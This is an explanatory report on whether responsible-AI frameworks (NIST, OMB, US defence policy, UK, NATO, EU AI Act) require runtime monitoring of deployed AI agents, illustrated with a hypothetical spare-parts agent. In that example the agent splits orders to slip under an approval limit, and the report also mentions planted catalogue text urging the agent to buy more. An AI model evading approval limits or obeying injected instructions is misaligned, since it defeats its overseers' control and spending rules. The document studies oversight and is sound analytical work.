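# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI agents under responsible-AI frameworks

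## What is runtime monitoring, and when does a framework require it?

Runtime monitoring is the observation of a computer system while it runs, by software or people able to raise an alarm or intervene. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, and monitoring it means checking those steps as the agent takes them. Armed forces, governments and companies deploy such agents under responsible-AI frameworks, which are sets of principles, policies, processes or worksheets meant to make AI use lawful, safe and accountable. A worksheet is a form on which a project team answers questions to show that it follows a framework. Whether a framework requires anyone to monitor an agent after deployment depends on the text's legal force and on how much it specifies about monitoring, and a text can have either one without the other.

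### An agent that orders spare parts

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) defines agentic systems as those that act autonomously towards a specified goal without a pre-defined script. It treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its goal and surroundings are more complex, and when it is more adaptable and autonomous. By this definition, a chatbot alone is not an agent, but a system that takes a research question, searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings is one.

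In a hypothetical case, a depot that maintains a fleet of trucks deploys an agent to keep spare parts in stock. The agent forecasts demand, queries the stock databases of two warehouses and places orders with suppliers. It can place orders of up to $10,000 each on its own, but a logistics officer must approve anything larger. The company that built the agent is the provider, and the depot, which uses it, is the deployer.

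A clerk instructs the agent to stock enough brake pads for the next 90 days. The agent reads the maintenance records, forecasts a need for 340 pads, finds 210 in the two warehouses and orders the missing 130 at $60 each. The order comes to $7,800, so no officer sees it, and the agent reports that it has finished. One run covers everything from the clerk's instruction to that end state.

The trace is the ordered record of what happened in the run: the instruction, the text the model produced at each step, every tool call and its result, and any approval. If one warehouse's database had returned an error and the agent had treated it as "no stock", the purchase order would look normal, and only the trace would show the mistake. A trace exists only if someone has built the instrumentation, meaning the code, sensors and storage that produce the records.

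### Four activities that share a name

Suppose the agent starts to split large orders. It needs $27,000 worth of gearboxes, and within an hour it places three $9,000 orders with the same supplier, each under the limit.

Logging stores the three calls, but no one may ever read them. In a periodic review, an analyst checks the quarter's orders and finds the split, perhaps three months after the gearboxes arrived. Runtime monitoring catches it in progress. A program adds up the agent's orders to each supplier as the agent places them. At the second call, when the total would reach $18,000, the program holds the order and alerts the officer. Incident reporting begins only after someone recognises that something went wrong. The depot then tells the provider, its headquarters or a regulator, who can warn other users of the same agent.

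A framework that requires "monitoring" without further detail could mean any of these, and adding the word "continuous" narrows it down less than one would expect. In computer security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given "continuous monitoring" an official definition. Route Fifty (2011), a news outlet for state and local officials, reported the release of the NIST guideline that defines it as maintaining "ongoing awareness" of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. A note in NIST's glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* defines "continuous" as at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based decisions, so a yearly check qualifies if the responsible officials decide that once a year is sufficient.

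A second glossary entry, NIST's *continuous monitoring*, lists that meaning and a quite different one, in which automated procedures ensure that nobody circumvents security controls, or track the actions of people suspected of misuse. This second meaning is close to runtime monitoring. Logging can also be called continuous monitoring, since a system that writes a record at every step collects data continuously. Logging alone would not be enough under NIST's older security guidance. The outcomes of the Monitor step in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* include analysing the output, responding to it and having a process for reporting to management. But an AI policy that uses the term "continuous monitoring" does not automatically include those conditions.

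### NIST's definition and its six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official attempt to sort out the vocabulary of AI monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". To map it, the center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from federal agencies, industry, academia and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers.

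Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" and "monitoring" separately. Post-deployment is the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, so a trial of the parts agent in one workshop counts if its orders are real. Monitoring is any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", with tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering as examples. This definition covers logging, periodic review and runtime monitoring, so runtime monitoring is best understood as the narrow part of it in which someone or something observes runs as they happen and can act. They limit the scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and exclude measures of the wider world such as how many firms adopt AI.

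Two reviewers then sorted the statements from the workshops and excerpts from the papers into six categories. The table lists each category with its guiding question and a matching check on the parts agent.

| Category | NIST's guiding question | Applied to the spare-parts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The depot compares each month's forecast with the parts that mechanics actually drew from stock. |
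| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | A program counts how often the warehouse databases fail to answer and how long each run takes. |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | The depot measures how long officers look at an order before approving it, since approvals within two seconds suggest that nobody is reading. |
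| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A program searches supplier catalogues for planted text that instructs the agent to buy more. |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A check confirms that every order went to an approved supplier and stayed within the spending rules. |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Headquarters looks at whether many depots with the same agent are together draining the supply of a part that ambulances also need. |

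The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. The split gearbox order breaches the spending rules, so it belongs under compliance, but it is just as much a sign that the agent no longer works as intended. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature. The difficulties raised about compliance were mostly about what to monitor and less about how to monitor it. This limited coverage is a problem for anyone trying to find out what a framework requires.

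### Why passing tests does not settle later behaviour

The depot would test the agent before giving it a budget. Test and evaluation, the disciplined gathering and judging of evidence about how a system behaves, can rule out many problems but not all of them, for reasons that apply especially strongly to agents.

Rao and colleagues quote a warning from earlier work at their own center that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it exactly the same task twice. Testing can therefore miss occasional failures. If 1% of runs end in a wrong order, and runs fail independently, the probability that 100 test runs all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 50 runs a day, the depot would then get a wrong order roughly every other day.

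The surroundings also change. Flehmig and colleagues expect that even a system with a perfect test score, which they concede is impossible in practice, would be unreliable in operation, because tests cover only a snapshot of the situations it will meet. They distinguish two kinds of data shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. For example, a hard winter may bring in far more flat batteries than the agent's training data reflected, but a flat battery still needs replacing. In a semantic shift, the right answers themselves change, as when a manufacturer reassigns its part numbers and the code that used to fetch brake pads now fetches brake discs. They consider this the more severe threat because it invalidates the rules the system has learned. Both are forms of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier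 evidence less reliable.

Memory can change the agent itself. If, after one late delivery, the parts agent stores a note that a supplier is unreliable, every later run starts from a state that no tester examined. Such adaptation is meant to help, and sometimes it will. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the methods now in common use adapt so poorly to unforeseen situations that they become a source of unreliability. Their argument is conceptual and based on a literature review, so it identifies where to expect failures but doesn't measure how many there are.

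After deployment, test results serve as a baseline against which people compare the agent's later behaviour. A baseline needs a threshold, a stated value at which behaviour that departs from it triggers a response. If the agent's forecasts were off by 8% in testing and are off by 15% in June, somebody must have decided beforehand whether 15% is a problem.

### Statute, internal policy, contract, guidance

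A requirement to monitor can reach the depot with very different force behind it.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and regulators or courts can enforce it. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which mandates post-market monitoring (monitoring once a system is on the market or in use) for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. They add that the Act requires appropriate monitoring but doesn't prescribe exact techniques. Each duty in a statute binds only from the date it starts to apply, which can be well after the law enters into force.

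Binding internal policy governs the organisation that issues it and the bodies under its authority. A leading American example is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. Congress required such a memorandum in a 2020 law, but OMB writes the content and can change it. The 2025 memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia, and describe their contents as minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they can use AI.

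OMB's memorandum requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI function. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing, on the ground that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must then certify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The memorandum does not cover AI that serves as a component of a national security system, and it gives the public no rights. Whether the monitoring requirement covers the parts agent therefore depends on who runs it and what it buys. At a civilian agency, someone could argue that orders for brake pads affect safety, but the same argument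 would be weak for seat covers. The memorandum would not apply if the agent were part of a military system that counts as a national security system.

A contract term binds only the parties, but it can bind a provider that the deployer's internal policy cannot reach, and the provider may hold records that the deployer needs. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on purchasing, requires federal agencies to write into AI contracts their own ability to monitor performance, risks and effectiveness regularly. OMB gives quarterly or biannual monitoring as an example, and a quarterly check would find the split gearbox orders long after delivery. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data they have defined, which the vendor should not be able to see. Agencies are only "encouraged to require" monitoring by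 the vendor. The mandatory term therefore ensures that agencies can monitor, but whether they do so during the contract is left to a looser duty of "effective system oversight".

There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. NIST AI 800-4 is even weaker because it records what practitioners find difficult and sets no duties. However, a policy or contract can make guidance compulsory.

### The six questions

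The six questions below allow a comparison of such different kinds of text. No standards body has adopted them, but an inspector would need the answers to tell whether a deployer was monitoring as required. The table answers each question for one narrow risk, order splitting, and pairs it with the closest issue that Rao and colleagues list as unresolved.

| Question | An answer for the spare-parts agent | Nearest unsettled matter in NIST AI 800-4 |
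|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor measure? | The combined value of orders to one supplier within 24 hours | What: are existing metrics sufficient? |
| From which records? | The order calls in the traces, with price, supplier and time | How: which measurement methods carry over from testing? |
| Against what threshold? | $10,000 without an officer's approval | A gap: how to establish baselines and deviation thresholds |
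| How often? | At every order, before it goes out | When: what is the right cadence? |
| Who does it? | A monitoring program, with alarms to the logistics officer on duty | Who: who is responsible for monitoring? |
| With what response? | The program holds the order until the officer approves or cancels it | Who: who is responsible for remediating incidents? |

NIST groups the open questions under who, what, when, why and how. The yardstick leaves out why because an inspector cannot check a purpose against a trace. It lists the response as a separate item because practitioners told NIST that the plan for handling a detected anomaly was often unclear, and an alarm that nobody has to answer is hardly better than a log. One workshop participant asked about cadence, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

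OMB's memorandum on the use of AI is binding on federal agencies, but it answers none of the six questions. Rao and colleagues cite it in a footnote to the word "continuous" in their definition, as the source of agencies' continuous monitoring requirements. The phrase does appear in the memorandum, in passages on infrastructure and cybersecurity, but the clause that binds agencies on high-impact AI requires "testing and periodic human review", and only "where feasible". Agencies must look for adverse impacts on performance and security, design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its context, and apply "appropriate mitigations". These requirements give a direction on all the questions except records and the threshold, but they don't specify a metric, an interval, a named role or a defined response for any of them. Two agencies could therefore do very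 different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

A text can also do the opposite, listing the right elements of monitoring but leaving their details blank. In Open Security Architecture's copy of NIST's catalogue of security controls, CA-7, "Continuous Monitoring", calls for monitoring against metrics that the organisation defines, analysis of the results, response actions, and reports on the system's status. The recipients and frequency of those reports are blanks marked "organization-defined". Leaving them open is reasonable because different controls may need different monitoring frequencies, a point from the control's discussion that Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* reproduces. An interval that suits gearbox orders would be far too long for a system that adjusts a ventilator. But whoever fills in the blanks decides how useful the requirement is. A depot could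 write in "the commander" and "once a year", and its commander might then hear about the split orders eleven months after the agent placed them.

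## Do military AI principles and policies require monitoring after fielding?

If the depot with the spare-parts agent belongs to the US military, the civilian memoranda may not apply to it, and any duty to monitor has to come from defence policy. American defence policy has called for monitoring of fielded AI since 2021, though mostly by telling offices to build test frameworks or write guidance. The rules for autonomous weapons come closest to defining a trigger, which is a change to the system. The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025, so its documents carry both names.

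### The 2020 principles

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to both combat and non-combat functions. They are internal policy, so they bind the Department's own staff.

"Reliable" means that AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and that their safety, security and effectiveness will be subject to testing and assurance within those uses "across their entire life-cycles". A life cycle includes the years in service, so the principle calls for some measurement after fielding. It sets no interval, so a depot that retested its agent once a year could claim to comply. The principle also requires testing only within the defined uses. If the depot defined the agent's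 use as ordering parts and clerks began asking it to negotiate prices, no test would cover that use, and the depot would find out only if someone looked at the clerks' requests.

Under the "governable" principle, the Department will "design and engineer" AI capabilities that work as intended and can recognize and avoid unintended consequences. It must also be possible to switch off "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Whether this wording requires anyone to monitor a running system is debatable.

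The operative words of the "Traceable" principle cover methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation rather than traces of runs. An auditor could learn from these how a team built the agent, but not which orders the agent placed on a particular afternoon.

### The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 Pathway

The Department of Defense added real-time monitoring to its policy in May 2021 with *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, a memorandum signed by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks (Department of Defense, 2021). The memorandum reaffirms the principles for AI "of any scale", in warfighting and business applications, which includes a spare-parts agent. It also sets out six tenets. The second, "Warfighter Trust", calls for training and for a test framework that "integrates real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback".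 A confidence metric estimates how likely a model's output is to be right.

The memorandum tells people to establish the framework, with monitoring as one part of it, so it does not clearly impose a duty to monitor after fielding. A test team could stream measurements from an agent during a two-week trial, switch the instruments off when the trial ended, and argue that it had integrated real-time monitoring into testing.

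Hicks gave a working council 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to deliver a final plan. The plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, is dated June 2022. The Department of Defense's September 2022 fact sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)*, describes the Pathway as "the overarching guidance" for putting responsible AI into effect.

The Pathway (Department of Defense, 2022) divides the work into numbered lines of effort and names offices to lead them. Line 2.2.3 calls for guidance setting out the responsibilities and authorities of program offices, which buy and manage systems, to monitor how their AI performs after fielding. The guidance is to cover metrics and the instrumentation tools that support them. Program offices are also to establish processes for operators to report changes in performance, emergent behaviour and disengagements.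 At the depot, the program office would monitor the agent's performance, and the logistics officer who noticed three $9,000 orders for gearboxes would have a process for reporting them.

This is a good provision by the standards of the field. It names who monitors, and it reflects the fact that a metric is useless without instrumentation. But its instruction is only to "promulgate guidance". Until someone issues that guidance, a program office is responsible for monitoring but has no metric to use.

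Other lines of effort supply parts of the same machinery:

- Planning guidance should cover resources for "post-deployment monitoring and retraining".
- Vendors should give operators traceable feedback on a system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
- Standard contract language should provide for performance monitoring and for data rights, without which the Department might be unable to read its own agent's records.
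- A test toolkit should include tools that detect natural degradation and adversarial attacks, and that can notify testers or operators while an attack is going on.

The last item is the closest the Pathway comes to runtime monitoring, but its live notification covers only attacks. The split gearbox orders involve no attacker, so such a tool could work perfectly without flagging them. The Pathway also planned a product toolkit built around guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Department's office for buying commercial technology. The guidelines' worksheets contain questions for project teams.

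### Weapons that change, and the test manuals

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department rewrote in January 2023, binds the whole Department but covers a narrower subject. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, takes that wording from the Congressional Research Service. The directive also requires interfaces that show a weapon's status and let trained operators switch its functions on and off.

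Unless it is in an exempt category, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. After smaller changes, testers rerun earlier tests to check that critical safety features have not degraded, and they examine any new operating states, including any that result from the system's learning.

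This is the firmest post-fielding duty in the American texts, but it depends entirely on somebody noticing the change. Changes that a system learns in the field may not come with a version number, as a software update does. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent which retains state is a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Applying the directive to such a system therefore requires monitoring that the directive doesn't spell out.

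The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. An update would supersede the 2023 text, which was still current when the President signed the memorandum. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a gap. The definition determines which systems must be retested, and an agent that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapon.

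The Department's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing puts a system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions. A February 2025 guidebook advises on the developmental testing that comes earlier. Both documents are for people gathering evidence for a decision about a system. That evidence makes a good baseline, but a test report doesn't assign anyone to monitor the system after fielding.

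To assess how far test evidence extends, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices across three stages, the last of which is post-deployment monitoring. They identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system being tested, including that its behaviour repeats from trial to trial and that evidence stays current until somebody changes the system. They argue that agents weaken all eight, so even when the test results are sound and the requirements clear, the inference from behaviour in the test to behaviour in the field no longer holds.

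The study recommends doing part of the assurance work after fielding, through behavioural monitoring, fresh baselines, detection of drifting goals and staged fielding. The decision to field then becomes "a continuing act", in which evidence expires and someone is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Because the study relies on documents and expert interviews, it identifies unsupported inferences but gives no failure rate for fielded agents. Still, it clarifies what the older phrase "across their entire life-cycles" requires. If some evidence can be gathered only in service, then an agent that nobody measures in service does not meet the "reliable" principle, even if it tested well before fielding.

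### What the 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which directs all components to become "AI-first" and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day.

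Three of its orders bear on monitoring. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the Department must clear "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and the authorisations that systems need before they can operate. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. It also calls for a delivery schedule that lets vendors' latest models reach troops within 30 days of public release.

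The 30-day rule matters most for an agent. If the depot measured an 8% forecast error with one model and the vendor swaps in another, the 8% figure doesn't apply to the new model. When models are replaced quickly, a baseline may last only a few months. The depot can rerun its tests after every swap or compare the new model's live behaviour with the old one's, but the strategy requires neither.

It does require a different kind of measurement after deployment. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs AI policy for the Department, must create metrics for deployment speed and operational cycle time and report them monthly for seven lead projects. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and the Department will rely largely on those results to decide which capabilities to fund and which to retire. This counts as monitoring under the broad definition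 in NIST AI 800-4. It also answers more of the six questions than the 2020 principles do, since it specifies who measures, how often, and what the results affect. But the speed and usage metrics would not flag an agent that splits orders to avoid an approval limit, because it would score well on both.

The strategy also has a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", on models free of ideological "tuning" and of vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and on contracts that permit "any lawful use". It contains nothing on life-cycle assurance or disengagement.

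The strategy does not revoke the principles, the 2021 memorandum or the Pathway. It instructs the Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that all existing AI guidance "aligns" with the new directives, which leaves the old texts in place but gives that office a mandate to rewrite them. The official website now files the 2020 announcement in a "historical collection", but that label only marks old web pages and does not repeal anything. Older documents also remain in use elsewhere. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites as its authority both the January strategy and the earlier Department of Defense strategy for data, analytics and AI adoption.

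The principles most likely still apply, but with weaker backing. The monitoring provisions in the Pathway are non-statutory, so the board can waive them, which it could not do with a statutory duty. According to *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from INSS, the National Defense University's research institute, both armed services committees wrote provisions into their versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act for AI governance frameworks and for teams to oversee and assess models. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for program managers, treats the act as a binding counterpart to the January memorandum. Teams that assess models are useful, but assessing a model is different from monitoring an agent's runs.

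### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a time, presidential policy required monitoring of some military AI. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 came with a companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which included ongoing monitoring among its minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. The framework covered the national security systems that OMB's civilian memoranda leave out.

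NSPM-11 removed that foundation in June 2026. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the directive rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, adds "and associated guidance". The framework was the main piece of that guidance, so it was presumably rescinded too.

The new memorandum has its own assurance pillar. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that agencies must test it for security and reliability. The memorandum also directs OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, to issue policy on governing AI. Any specific monitoring duties will be in that policy.

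One provision already affects who can respond to an alarm. Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system, and the White House fact sheet describes this as a ban on doing so without prior approval. The provision is meant to stop vendors from switching off systems that troops rely on, but a vendor is often best placed to notice a fault in its own model. If the provider of the parts agent sees it splitting orders across forty depots on a Saturday night, the provider can warn the Department and propose a fix, and someone in the Department must then be available to approve it.

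Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a turn from "cautious governance first" to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more custodial stance in the memorandum and in an executive order on AI security from the same week. The memorandum's controls on vendors fit the custodial reading, but its wording on monitoring is too general to support either reading very well.

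### Agent Network

One of the January strategy's seven lead projects, "Agent Network", was to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department announced the capability in June 2026. As Richard and colleagues describe the announcement, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and the Department commits to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

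*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, promised in a statement to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Describing present practice, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

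The promise about Agent Network leaves most of the six questions open. It mentions testing, evaluation and oversight but specifies no metric, record, threshold or response. Its time span is also ambiguous, because "fielding" can mean the months in which units receive a system or the whole period in which they use it. Under the first meaning, the oversight could end once the last headquarters has access.

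This gap is a problem for an agent that chooses which intelligence feeds to query, because the officer who reviews its options sees only information from the feeds it chose. If the agent gradually stopped querying a slow but accurate source, every option it presented might still look reasonable. Comparing the queries in its traces with those from earlier months would reveal the change, but reading the options would not. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody can assume human oversight "from the mere presence of an operator", because delegation among agents leaves an operator less time to intervene.

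### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

The UK's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is internal Ministry of Defence policy, and its first part is a directive that staff must follow. It implements five ethical principles from the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The reliability principle requires systems to perform within acceptable parameters and the ministry to regularly review and test those parameters, particularly as systems learn or move to new contexts. This goes a step further than the American "reliable" principle because someone must define acceptable performance, in effect setting a threshold, and revisit that definition. The policy leaves the threshold's value and the review interval to each project.

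The six principles in NATO's October 2021 AI strategy are a political commitment among allies. The reliability principle closely follows the American wording. The governability principle makes a small but important change by covering how allies develop and *use* AI applications, where the American text has "design and engineer".

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It repeats the commitment to testing over the whole life cycle. For self-learning or continuously updating systems, it adds that states should ensure critical safety features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". Monitoring is only an example here, so a state could choose retesting instead. It is also unclear whether the parts agent would count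 as self-learning, because its notes about late suppliers change its behaviour but not the underlying model.

The table compares the texts that give at least a partial answer to the six questions.

| Text | What? | From which records? | Threshold? | How often? | By whom? | Response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense principles, 2020 | Safety, security, effectiveness; unintended behaviour | Not stated | Not stated | Across the life cycle | The Department | Disengage or deactivate |
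| Department of Defense memorandum, 2021 | Algorithm confidence, user feedback | Not stated | Not stated | "Real-time" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Department of Defense Pathway, 2022 | Performance, with metrics left to guidance | Instrumentation left to guidance | Not stated | After fielding, no interval | Program offices, with reports from operators | Notify and report |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Critical safety features | Results of repeated tests | No degradation | After a change | Testers and senior officials | More testing or a new review |
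| Department of War strategy, 2026 | Speed, usage, mission impact | Not stated | Not stated | Monthly for speed | Chief Digital and AI Office | Change funding or retire the system |
| UK reliability principle | Performance | Not stated | Acceptable parameters, set by the project | "Regularly" | The ministry | Not stated |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Safety features of self-learning systems | Not stated | No degradation | Not stated | Endorsing states | Disengage or deactivate, for example |

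The column on records is nearly empty. Only the Pathway gets as far as instrumentation, and it hands the subject to guidance.

### Does "governable" require anyone to watch?

The "governable" principle arguably already requires runtime monitoring. Nobody can disengage a misbehaving system unless a person or program has observed the misbehaviour. The principle refers to *deployed* systems that *demonstrate* unintended behaviour, which implies an observer, and it lists the ability to detect before the ability to switch off. The Department's later 2021 memorandum and Pathway support this reading by presenting monitoring as part of carrying out the principles.

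On the competing reading, engineers can satisfy the principle before fielding. It says the Department "will design and engineer" capabilities that possess certain abilities, and a system can possess an ability that nobody uses. Similarly, a carmaker can satisfy a rule on brakes without checking how people drive. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre when the principles came out, also explained "governable" in terms of a design feature. *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Alva Review-Courier, 2020) quotes him as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour.

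*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended adapting "governable" to NIST's term "safe". The recommendation is not binding, but adopting it would have strengthened the case for requiring monitoring, because NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework discusses real-time monitoring alongside the ability to shut a system down as approaches to safety.

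The second reading fits the words better. If the Department had wanted to require monitoring, it could have written that it will monitor deployed systems, and the Pathway used nearly those words two years later. But the second reading still requires the fielded system to be able to detect unintended consequences. For an agent, that means instrumentation that captures tool calls and their results, plus some means of recognising a bad pattern among them. A parts agent that can be switched off but leaves no usable trace fails the principle on either reading.

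The two readings give different results when an agent can be monitored but no one monitors it. Suppose the provider built in complete traces, a program that can add up orders by supplier, and a button that halts the agent, but the depot never turned the program on. If "governable" is an engineering requirement, the agent meets it. The gearbox orders still go through, and the depot has neglected the life-cycle assurance in "reliable", which it could meet with a review next spring. That is tolerable for gearboxes but much harder to accept for the systems in the April targeting doctrine, in which AI initiates the action and the human's remaining role is to monitor it.

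## Do civilian laws and frameworks require monitoring after deployment?

The EU's AI Act would not cover the targeting systems in the April doctrine, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian uses, it goes further than the American texts: it makes monitoring a legal duty, divides the work between provider and deployer, and backs the duty with fines. These rules apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a July 2026 law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) or "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed most of the relevant articles until December 2027 or later. US federal policy already binds civilian agencies, but in much vaguer terms. Singapore's voluntary text offers the most guidance on monitoring agents.

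### When an agent counts as high-risk

Suppose a city bus company, rather than a military depot, runs the spare-parts agent. The AI Act classifies a system mainly by its use, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the product laws in Annex I (such as those on medical devices and lifts) and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and policing. Ordering brake pads meets neither condition, so the bus company would have none of the monitoring duties below.

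If the company also lets the agent assign repair jobs to mechanics based on how fast each finished earlier jobs, the agent becomes high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking mechanics by speed is profiling. If the provider sold the agent only for ordering parts, the bus company also takes on the provider's duties, because it changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one.

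Building an agent on a general-purpose model does not determine whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) give an important role to the "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, and high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, the intended purpose includes those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough when the marketing promotes such uses. For example, a vendor whose demonstration video shows its office agent ranking job applicants could not rely on terms that forbid it.

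Human approval doesn't change the classification either, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. An agent that assigns jobs would still be high-risk even if a foreman approved every assignment. According to a vendor's blog post, *European Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI classification*, the draft treats an orchestrating agent and its sub-agents as one system, so a company could not avoid the classification by dividing the work among several agents. That seems right, since classification depends on the purpose of the whole system, but it is a vendor's interpretation of a draft. The Commission published the non-binding draft on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for the final version.

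### From the log to the incident report

Monitoring a high-risk agent starts with logging, which is the provider's responsibility. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The records must help identify when a system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, and they must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

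The article specifies what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a station. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that assigns jobs, so its provider could record each final assignment and leave out the tool calls that led to it. A regulator might object that nobody could tell from such a log why one mechanic never gets the easy jobs, but would have to base the objection on the purposes of logging, because no required field is missing.

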